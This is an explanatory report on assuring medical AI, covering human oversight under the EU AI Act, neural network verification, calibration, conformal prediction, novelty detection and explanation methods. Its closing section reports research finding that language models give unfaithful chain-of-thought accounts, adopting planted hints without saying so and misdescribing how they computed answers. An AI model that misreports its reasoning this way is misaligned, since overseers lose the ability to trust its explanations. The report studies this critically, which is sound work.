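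Even after someone finds a fault, the resulting errors can be harder to locate in AI than in conventional software. Staff can use the warning about pounds to find every affected dose, but a warning that the X-ray reader misses a fifth of collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain doesn't show which X-rays it got wrong. The radiologist has to read all X-rays from such patients with extra care. The maker of a generative model may not even be able to say which group of cases is affected, and the error may not recur when someone asks again. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

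### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The table lists the five abilities in the European Commission's *Article 14*, with invented examples for the opioid pump.

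| The person overseeing the system must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | The nurse knows that few patients in the training data had failing kidneys |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training covers how often reviewers accept wrong doses |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows the units and the change from the last dose |
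| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | She can enter her own dose |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | A button switches the pump to its fallback dose |

Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 requires separate verification of a result by two people only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces.

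The article is strongest on authority, since it gives reviewers the right to overrule the system and the means to stop it. Its requirement about automation bias is weaker, because the doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning to use AI critically and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The article sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch and doesn't mention how much time they should have.

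*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The division matters because the provider can improve the system's display, but only the hospital using it decides how many X-rays a radiologist must check in an hour.

### Designs that improve review

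A common proposal is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's, which lets the hospital count how often they abandon a right answer. There is little evidence that this improves decisions. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

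That trial doesn't settle which order catches more errors. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors, so deferring to it usually helped. But recording an answer first is clearly not enough, since all the doctors in Chanda's study did so and still caught only a third of the model's errors.

Everett and colleagues also found that doctors' answers appeared to influence the AI's. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI was instructed to disregard them, but in a sample of these cases its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A safer design would withhold the doctor's answers until the AI had produced its own.

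Warnings about particular outputs may help more. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

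The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The light may also work better on planted errors than on natural ones, because the three rating models may make the same natural errors. A green light on wrong advice could make the doctor less likely to question it.

Makers can also adjust which errors reach the reviewer. Chen's team advises them to set the AI's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms. But the team warns against simply adding marks, since readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

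If an AI is very accurate, the hospital could have a second radiologist read the X-rays on which the AI and the first radiologist disagree. In the example where the AI makes one error in 1,000, she would read 509 of 10,000 X-rays, or about 5%. If she doesn't know which answer came from the AI, its reputation can't influence her. The first radiologist must also read each X-ray before seeing the AI's result, or many of the disagreements will never appear.

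The hospital can measure how often a radiologist catches the AI's errors by adding old X-rays with AI results known to be wrong to her queue. If she catches 40 of 50, her true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%, and the maker can use that range in the safety case. The planted cases would also give her practice at finding errors. The software must remove each planted case before its result enters a real patient's record, and testers can check this with ordinary software tests.

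## Proofs, uncertainty estimates and detection of unfamiliar inputs

A radiologist reviewing the X-ray reader's results would do better if she knew which ones to doubt, and would have less to review if the maker could prove that some errors never happen. Solvers can prove that a network never gives a forbidden output for a stated range of inputs. To help her decide which results to doubt, other methods attach a probability to each answer or look for inputs unlike the training data.

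The maker has to decide how far its safety case can rely on these techniques. A technique counts as ready if it supports a claim that a hazard analysis can use, rests on assumptions that people can check during operation, and has already been used in a fielded or certified system. The pump's fixed dose ceiling meets all three conditions. The claim is that the dose never exceeds 0.1 mg/kg/h, the main assumption is that the patient's recorded weight is right (which a scale in the bed can check), and hospitals already use pumps with dose limits. A technique that falls short may still provide supporting evidence, which a safety case can cite but shouldn't depend on, and one too weak even for that counts as research.

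### How a solver proves a property

A property has two parts, a region of inputs and an output that must not occur for any input in that region. The solver searches the region for an input that produces the forbidden output. It finds one, called a counterexample, shows that none exists, or runs out of time.

Suppose a tiny dosing network takes a pain score x between 0 and 10 and has two neurons, a and b:

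a = max(0, x − 2)

b = max(0, x − 6)

dose = 0.02 × a − 0.02 × b

The dose is in mg/kg/h, and the property to be proved is that it never exceeds 0.1. The solver first makes a quick estimate of the maximum dose. Over the whole region, a lies between 0 and 8 and b between 0 and 4, so the dose can't exceed 0.02 × 8 − 0.02 × 0 = 0.16. That is above the limit, but it doesn't show that the network breaks it. The estimate is too loose because it treats the two neurons as unrelated, when a can't be 8 while b is 0.

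The solver splits the problem into cases by fixing each neuron as either on or off, where off means an output of zero. In each case, the network becomes a simple linear formula.

| Neuron a | Neuron b | Pain score | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| On | Off | 2 to 6 | 0.02 × (x − 2), at most 0.08 |
| On | On | 6 to 10 | 0.08 |
| Off | On | Impossible | None |

The dose never exceeds 0.08, so the property holds for every score between 0 and 10, including fractional scores that a tester would be unlikely to try. If the limit had been 0.07, the solver would have returned a counterexample, such as a pain score of 6.

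Two neurons have four combinations of on and off, and 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their solver avoids checking most of the combinations. It lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after five repairs. Each split also tightens the limits on other neurons. Often, after the solver had split about a tenth of the neurons, each of the others had only one possible state left.

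### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tried their solver on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that together took up less than 3 MB. Each prototype network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and produces five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and the others for a weak or strong turn to either side. Testers had run earlier versions of the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give bad advice between the tested points.

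The team checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
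| The advice is consistent within a particular region (six properties) | 1 each | Four proved, one violated, one out of time |

Checking the first property alone took about 110 hours of computing. The single violation in the last row was a real fault, in which a network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had also found it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable and showed that the requirement was badly written. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so one that has just advised a turn may go on advising it when the other aircraft is far away.

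All these proofs concern the advice. None shows that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision, which was left to later work. A proof about a distance of 500 metres is also no help if the sensor reports 500 when the true distance is 50. The solver rounded its arithmetic to save time. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding errors small but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

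### What solvers can handle in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verification tools on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

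The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track. That figure depends on which problems people submit, and some submitters remove the easy cases first, so it doesn't estimate what share of real networks the tools could verify.

The largest network entered, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in one ACAS Xu network. The number of inputs that can vary probably matters as much as size. One set contains networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the best tools settled 20 of its 21 problems. In another set, networks with under four million parameters take small photographs made up of 3,072 numbers as input, and the best tool settled 160 of 200 problems. The comparison is rough because the second set excludes the easiest photographs. Transformers, the design behind today's language models,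 are harder still. One proposed set uses transformers cut down to two or three layers, which classified only about 60% of photographs correctly.

Solvers are conventional software, and they have bugs. The organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples from 8 of the 13 tools. One tool, which had a last-minute bug, accounted for 955 of these, but even the winner had one. A manufacturer that cites a proof therefore has to justify its trust in the solver. It could compare the answers of two solvers, but the solvers may share code. At least one entry in 2026 used a library from the winning team.

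A better solution is for the solver to write out each proof in full so that a much simpler program can check it. The organisers hope to require this eventually. It would be particularly useful for a tool like Vibecheck, which came second and was built by two researchers in two months with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck had no incorrect results in the main track, but a regulator might reasonably hesitate to rely on its code. A separate checker would let the regulator verify the proofs without relying on that code.

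The opioid pump's dosing network would suit these tools because its inputs are a few numbers with plain meanings. Its maker could try to prove that a patient with worse kidney function never gets a higher dose than an otherwise identical patient with better function. A proof would give inspectors back some of the traceability they lost when the network replaced the written rule. The competition's old format for stating properties couldn't express this one, because it compares two runs of the same network, but the format introduced in 2026 can.

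For small networks of this kind, formal verification is close to ready. A hazard analysis can use a proof that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, and conventional code can check during operation that the inputs are within the range the proof covers. The evidence is weakest on the third condition. The ACAS Xu networks were prototypes. Collins Aerospace submitted networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, but as a test case for solvers. Seven tools settled all 62 problems about them. For now, the proofs are supporting evidence. They would become ready for small networks once a regulator approved a product based on a proof that an independent program had checked.

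### Properties that nobody can write down

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to state because "directly ahead" means an angle close to zero. A network that looks for tumours takes the brightness values of pixels as its inputs. To prove that it never misses a tumour, the maker would have to specify for the solver which combinations of those values show one. Nobody knows how to write "there is a tumour in this image" as a set of inequalities, and the National Academies committee raises the same difficulty about a car in a photograph. If somebody found such a set, the hospital could use it to read the images and wouldn't need the network.

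Researchers have found a partial way round this. One set in the 2026 competition joins two networks. The first draws a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network has five inputs (the distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings), so a solver can check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. A similar network could draw scans with tumours of a chosen size, and the proof would then cover every tumour the network can draw. It wouldn't cover tumours that look different, which may be the ones a hospital most needs to know about.

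For a chat assistant, the property would have to hold for anything a patient might type. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only observe a model's answers may, in the worst case, have to test a number of texts proportional to the number of possible texts, which is far too many. It concludes that practical proofs must be restricted to a set of texts with a compact formal description, such as a simple grammar.

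A small version of this already exists. In another set from the competition, a language model converts a question to a medical chatbot and several rephrasings of it into lists of 30 numbers each. The solver then checks whether a small classifier gives the same result for every point in the smallest box containing those lists. Such a classifier could screen messages before they reach the chatbot. But the proof applies only inside the box, and a patient's own wording may fall outside it.

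Proofs about the meaning of images and free text are therefore still a research topic. This would change if, for example, someone wrote a formal description of tumours that radiologists accepted as covering real ones.

### Inputs crafted to cause errors

A solver can prove something narrower about a network that reads images, which is that no small change to a particular image will alter its answer. This would protect against the attack that turned a school bus into an ostrich. Researchers usually allow every pixel to change by a few steps on a scale of 255 brightness levels. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks whose developers trained them to make such proofs easier, on small photographs of everyday objects:

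| Largest change to each pixel | Correct on the original photograph | Correct, and proved to stay so |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |

These networks lost much of their accuracy when they were made resistant to larger changes. A hospital would be unlikely to accept that loss to guard against an attacker who first needs access to its images.

The National Academies committee adds that the proofs cover very restricted kinds of attack and don't scale to large networks. People have also fooled vision systems by putting stickers on real objects, which changes a few pixels by more than the proofs allow. The proofs also don't cover the shortcuts that are a greater concern in hospitals, because adding or removing a chest drain changes an image far more than two brightness steps. A robust answer can also be wrong. If the X-ray reader misses a collapsed lung,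 a solver may be able to prove that the reader will still miss it after any small change to the image.

Testers can also attack the network with software that searches for a change that causes an error. A successful search reveals a weakness, but testers learn much less from a failed one. One set of problems in the competition contains counterexamples deliberately hidden from the standard attacks. A tool called SobolBox searches for violations and can report that a property holds when its search suggests there are none. It answered all 21 problems about drawn vehicles, and the organisers penalised two of the answers.

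For medical images, robustness proofs are at best supporting evidence. They would deserve more weight if solvers could verify networks of normal accuracy on full-size X-rays, and if the proofs covered changes that occur in hospitals, such as a longer exposure or a tilted patient.

### Calibration

When no proof is possible, a component can still attach a probability to each answer. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, if the component gives each X-ray in a group a 20% chance of showing a collapsed lung, about 20% of them should show one. The National Academies committee applies the same definition to more complex outputs. If a car's software assigns a 99% probability to a set of places a pedestrian may be heading for, the pedestrian must end up at one of them 99% of the time.

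Suppose a network gives 1,000 X-rays a 90% chance of a collapse and only 750 of them show one. Developers can often correct such overconfidence with a single number. For example, setting a language model's temperature to 2 takes the square root of the odds, and the same adjustment here turns 90%, or 9 to 1, into 75%, or 3 to 1, and 99% into about 91%. The patients stay in the same order of risk, so the AUC doesn't change. According to the committee, calibration needs comparatively little data, but the data must closely resemble the cases the component will be used on.

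A calibrated component can still be useless. If 2% of patients have a collapsed lung, a program that gives everyone a 2% risk is calibrated but doesn't distinguish patients who have the condition from those who don't. Calibration across all patients can also hide errors within groups. Suppose the stated risk is 20%, but the true risk is 10% for men and 30% for women. With equal numbers of each, the component looks calibrated overall, although it overestimates the risk for men and underestimates it for women.

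Low risks are hard to check. Among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 1%, between 4 and 17 will usually turn out to be ill. The hospital would expect 5 if the risk were 0.5% and 15 if it were 1.5%, so 1,000 patients are too few to reliably distinguish either risk from 1%.

The National Academies committee distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or missing information in the case itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little training data. The distinction is useful because a technician may be able to retake a blurred image, but an image of a rare disease needs a specialist. A network's output probability can serve as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, developers can train several networks and compare their outputs. If five networks all give 50%, the image is probably ambiguous. If three give 3% and two give 95%, the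 training data probably didn't settle the answer. But five networks trained on the same X-rays may all rely on chest drains and give the same wrong answer.

Engineers can also measure how much they know about each kind of case. Herd and colleagues, who keep a separate failure estimate for each driving situation, calculate uncertainty as

u = W ÷ (N + W)

Here N is the number of cases seen, and W is typically 2 when each case is either a success or a failure. For the X-ray reader, u is 1% after 198 patients with a chest drain and 10% after 18 without one, even if it was right about all 18. u measures how little evidence there is about the reader, not its error rate. By the rule of three, 18 correct results out of 18 are still compatible with a miss rate of about 17%. The maker can use u to decide which patients to collect next.

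Hazard analyses can already use calibration, within limits. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the disease, and a hospital can check this against its own patients. Doctors have long used heart-attack risk calculators, which researchers check and correct in this way. The groups of patients have to be large enough, and the diagnoses have to arrive soon enough, for the hospital to notice when the probabilities become inaccurate. Diagnoses of a cancer that may take years to appear usually arrive too late, so calibration is then only supporting evidence.

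### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's probabilities into a list of possible answers and limits how often the list omits the right one. Two tools in the 2026 competition use it to get a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof, and one of the teams says it did so because of the size of networks.

Suppose a network gives each chest X-ray a probability for four findings: normal, pneumonia, heart failure and collapsed lung. The maker sets aside 999 X-rays whose true findings are known. Each X-ray's score is one minus the probability the network gave to the true finding, so a probability of 70% produces a score of 0.3. A higher score means a worse prediction.

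The maker is willing to leave out the right finding for 10% of patients. It sorts the 999 scores from smallest to largest and takes as its threshold the one in position

(999 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 900

Suppose the 900th smallest score is 0.85. For each new patient, the software then lists every finding with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%. If the probabilities for a patient are 70% for pneumonia, 18% for heart failure, 8% for a collapsed lung and 4% for normal, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure.

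The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 999, her score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the list includes her true finding. A poor network also reaches 90%, but with longer lists, so the maker has to report their length as well as the coverage, the share of patients whose list contains the right finding.

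The 90% is an average over many possible choices of the 999 X-rays. For any one choice, long-run coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%. With only 99 X-rays, it could easily be 84% or 95%.

It is also an average over patients. Suppose coverage is only 45% for one patient in ten and 95% for the rest:

0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 95% = 90%

If the errors are concentrated among patients without a chest drain, the software can omit the right finding for more than half of them and still meet a guarantee of listing it for 90% of patients overall. It could even miss a rare finding every time. If 2% of patients have a collapsed lung, the software could leave it off the list for all of them and still reach 90%, provided that it lists the right finding for about 92% of the other patients.

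The maker can avoid this by calibrating separately for each group of patients that matters. To meet its requirement to detect 95% of large collapses, it could take 199 patients with large collapses and use the 190th smallest of their scores as the cutoff. On average, the list would then leave out the collapse for at most 5% of such patients. The maker would need another 199 patients to make the same claim about large collapses in patients without a drain.

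Very strict targets are as unattainable here as they are with testing. To allow one omission in 1,000, the maker needs at least 999 calibration cases. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the last score, so the software has to list every possible finding for every patient. Allowing only one omission in a billion would require almost a billion cases.

A hospital might also misuse the lists by letting X-rays whose list has a single finding skip the urgent queue and sending those with several to a radiologist. The 90% applies to all patients together, so the error rate for single-finding lists could be higher than 10%. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 600 get a single finding, and the list is wrong for 100 patients. If all 100 are among the 600, the error rate for the X-rays that skip the urgent queue is 17%. The maker would have to measure that rate separately.

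The guarantee fails if new patients differ from the calibration patients, for example because the hospital has bought a new scanner. The National Academies committee notes that any calibration assumes some distribution of the cases the system will be used on, and that developers can adjust the calibration as cases come in. That adjustment has to wait until the hospital has confirmed the diagnoses.

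For now, conformal prediction is only supporting evidence, because its overall guarantee is too broad for most hazard analyses and its main assumption is hard to check quickly. It could become ready for use on findings that a hospital confirms within days, if the maker calibrated it for each group at risk and an approved device showed that the coverage held in practice.

### How detectors score unfamiliar inputs

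Calibrated probabilities and conformal lists are reliable only when new patients resemble earlier ones, so the maker also needs a way to identify patients who don't. The Toronto researchers' program compared two weeks of patients at a time, so it can't detect a single unusual X-ray, which requires a novelty detector that judges each image by itself.

Before a network gives its answer, it reduces the image to a shorter list of numbers called features. A common kind of detector measures how far a new image's features are from those of the training images. Suppose a network has two features, one for air around the lung and one for haze inside it. Normal training images lie near (0.1, 0.2) and collapsed lungs near (0.9, 0.2). A new image at (0.5, 0.9) is at a distance of

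√((0.5 − 0.1)² + (0.9 − 0.2)²) ≈ 0.81

from the normal images, and equally far from the collapsed lungs. If the maker has set the alarm at 0.3, the detector flags the image. The maker chooses the alarm level by looking at familiar images. If 5% of them are more than 0.3 away from the rest, one familiar X-ray in 20 will cause a false alarm.

Suppose a patient has swallowed a battery. None of the training images showed a swallowed object, so nothing in training led the network to develop a feature for one. If the patient's lungs are normal, the network places the image at (0.1, 0.2) with the healthy ones. The distance is then zero, so lowering the alarm level wouldn't help.

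The National Academies committee calls deep networks "lazy" because they learn to represent only what the training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from the familiar ones only in a way that never varied in the training data, a detector of unfamiliar inputs misses it. Networks trained without labels learn more of the variation in their data, but they have the same gap wherever the data didn't vary. Developers therefore train on data as varied as possible, though some variation may still be missing.

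Measuring how well a detector works is also difficult, because developers who manage to collect unfamiliar images usually want to train on them, which makes them familiar. The committee suggests holding back some kinds of unfamiliar image for testing and plotting how detection improves as developers train on more of the other kinds.

Testers then have to count kinds rather than images. Suppose they hold back ten kinds of unfamiliar X-ray, with 1,000 images of each, and the detector catches them all. The 10,000 images are good evidence about those ten kinds. As evidence about the next kind, they amount to ten trials:

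(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26

The detector could therefore miss about a quarter of future kinds of unfamiliar input. Even this estimate assumes that the kinds testers thought of are a fair sample of those that will occur.

Departures from the operational domain are easier for the maker to handle if it can list them in advance. Conventional software can check the patient's age and the type of machine as readily as the pump checks body weight. A classifier that looks for removed lungs provides supporting evidence. Testers can measure how often it recognises them, and the hospital can keep checking it by planting known examples, but the classifier makes mistakes and covers only the departures its developers listed.

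Detecting kinds of unfamiliar input that nobody has listed in advance is still a research problem. Hospitals could change that by logging every X-ray that a radiologist finds strange, whether or not the detector flagged it. To support a claim that a detector misses fewer than 10% of new kinds, they would need to see it catch about 30 different kinds in a row.

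## Explanations of model outputs

A novelty detector can warn a radiologist that an X-ray is unusual, but it doesn't explain the network's answer. Developers want explanations so they can find faults before release, such as a network that looks for chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. A clinician wants to know whether to accept a result for a particular patient. The patient may later ask why he got a certain dose, and an investigator will ask too if the dose hurt him.

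An explanation can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. A developer can use a method that is often wrong, because she can study 500 explanations and test any suspicion with an experiment. A radiologist has one explanation and perhaps 20 seconds to look at it. An investigator has months, but he needs a true account of the calculation, because a false one could lead him to investigate the wrong fault. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible, meaning it makes sense to the reader.

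### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that affected a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient. For each pixel, software calculates how fast the network's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

heat at pixel i = ∂(score) ÷ ∂(brightness of pixel i)

Suppose a tiny X-ray reader uses only two pixels, one at the edge of the lung and one where a chest drain would be, and its score for a collapsed lung is

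score = 3 × (lung pixel) + 8 × (drain pixel)

The gradient is 3 for the lung and 8 for the drain, so the drain stands out in the heat map and a developer would notice the shortcut immediately.

In a real network, the gradient differs from image to image, and it can miss features that affected the score. Suppose a score equals a feature's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for higher values. If the feature's value is 3, changing it slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero even though the feature produced the entire score. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images from a blank one to the real one. In this example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the series and 0 after that, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the feature's value of 3 gives 1, the full score.

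Other variants change where or how the software calculates the gradient. Grad-CAM calculates it at one of the network's last layers instead of at the pixels, which produces a coarse map. Guided Backpropagation works back to the pixels but sets negative gradients to zero on the way.

### Testing heat maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that explains the network should change completely as a result.

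| Method | What happened to the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | It changed |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | It stayed almost the same |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | It looked similar, but its positive and negative values no longer matched the original |

In another test, researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if that were the reason for the label. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. A doctor might be convinced by a crisp outline of the heart on an X-ray, even though a network that had learned nothing could have produced nearly the same picture.

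*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that these results depend on the task, so they are not a permanent ranking of the methods. Guided Backpropagation passed when the test used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A maker should therefore run the test on its own network and its own images. Even then, passing shows only that a map depends on the network, not that the map is right.

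*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) compared heat maps with where radiologists looked on chest X-rays. On a scale where 1 means identical, one radiologist's gaze matched the others' at 0.63, while the heat maps scored between 0.19 and 0.44. But gaze is a weak standard, because radiologists tend to look at the middle of any chest X-ray, and each one's gaze matched the others' only slightly better than it matched this general pattern.

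Outlines that experts draw around an abnormality are a better standard for judging maps that highlight the parts of an image behind a model's output. *MedicalPatchNet* uses them to compare Grad-CAM's maps with those of a network designed to be explainable by processing patches of the image separately. One of its measures divides the area that the map and the outline share by the total area they cover. If the outline contains 100 pixels and the map highlights 150, of which 50 are inside the outline, the score is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%.

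When a heat map scores low, the map may be wrong about the network, or the network may be using the wrong part of the image. If a network that reads X-rays relies on a chest drain, a perfectly faithful map highlights the drain and scores zero. Developers can find out which explanation is right by erasing the drain from the image and running the network again. Heat maps help them quickly choose which experiments to run.

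### Shapley values

Many medical models use named facts, such as age and blood results, instead of pixels. Developers can explain such a model's output by dividing it among the facts. The usual method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model uses a patient's old age and high lactate to predict their risk of death. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen.

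| Facts the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Old age only | 20% |
| High lactate only | 40% |
| Both | 70% |

The patient has both, so the explanation must account for the 60 points between 10% and 70%. The contribution of each fact depends on the order in which the software adds them. If age comes first, it adds 10 points, and if it comes after lactate, it adds 30. Lactate adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

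age: (10 + 30) ÷ 2 = 20 points

lactate: (30 + 50) ÷ 2 = 40 points

The two always add up to the full 60. With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations, so developers use a program such as SHAP, which, according to *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, makes estimates by running the model repeatedly. To leave a fact out, the software usually has to substitute a value from another patient, which can create impossible patients, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kg.

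Even exact Shapley values leave a lot out. A second model might predict 30% for old age alone and 50% for high lactate alone, with the other two risks unchanged. Age now adds 20 points and lactate 40 in either order, so this patient gets the same explanation from both models, even though the combination is especially dangerous only in the first.

A clinician could also easily misread the 40 points as the benefit of treating the lactate. If the first model received a normal lactate for this patient, its prediction would drop by 50 points, from 70% to 20%. Neither number measures the effect of treatment, because lactate may be a sign of the illness rather than its cause. Shapley values describe the model, so they are more useful for checking the model than for treating the patient.

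### The model that rated asthma as protective

A developer can avoid some of these problems by using a model that people can read directly. The best-known argument for doing so comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. Researchers predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on real patients. A less accurate method had produced readable rules, and one of these gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death.

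In the records, asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which was effective. If a hospital had used the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death to decide whom to admit, it could have sent asthmatics home without that care.

The project's members had not seen the asthma pattern in the neural networks, but assumed it was there because the networks had learned from the same kind of records. They knew ways to correct it, but rejected the networks because there might be similar patterns that nobody knew to look for. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The project instead used logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could correct it by changing one weight.

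Two decades later, Caruana's team trained a more flexible kind of readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up separate contributions:

log odds of death = constant + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

The model has 56 terms, where each f is a graph of one fact and each g is a chart of two facts together. The graph for age, for example, contributes −0.25 below age 50 and about 0.35 from age 85. This difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by e^0.6, or about 1.8, so a reader can see exactly how the model uses age by itself.

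The asthma pattern appeared again, along with others. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero. At a hospital that records a healthy patient's rate as 80, the model would be making predictions in a range where it had no data.

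Caruana's team could repair the asthma graph by deleting it or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. But the records contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care, so anyone redrawing the graph would have to guess how much to raise the risk. Deleting the graph may leave part of the pattern behind, because wheezing and chronic lung disease have their own graphs.

Some critics draw a different lesson from the story, that the project's mistake was to use such a model to judge who needed a hospital bed. The model correctly predicted what its data could show, which was who dies given the care that hospitals normally provide. Every patient's outcome depended on that care, not only the asthmatics'. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, partly agrees, calling the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers but not for decisions about treatment.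 The critics are right about the cause, but somebody still had to notice the problem, and in this case people noticed it because of a readable rule.

### A language model's written reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. The hospital's chat assistant might write that chest pain with breathlessness can mean a heart attack, that a heart attack needs treatment within hours, and that the patient should therefore call an ambulance. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It often improves the answer, and it looks like a ready-made explanation of it.

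Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, list the conditions a model's written reasoning must meet to be faithful. Each step must matter to the answer, so that replacing it with its opposite would make a difference. The answer must depend on the written steps and not on something else. The text must mention every important cause of the answer. They also require the steps to be sound, although a model that reasons badly could in principle describe its bad reasoning accurately.

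Testers can check whether a model's explanation leaves out a cause of its answer by planting a cause themselves. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers added a suggested answer to the question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal calculations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

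A model's explanation can be unfaithful even without a planted hint. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table of rough sums, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, as taught in school. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

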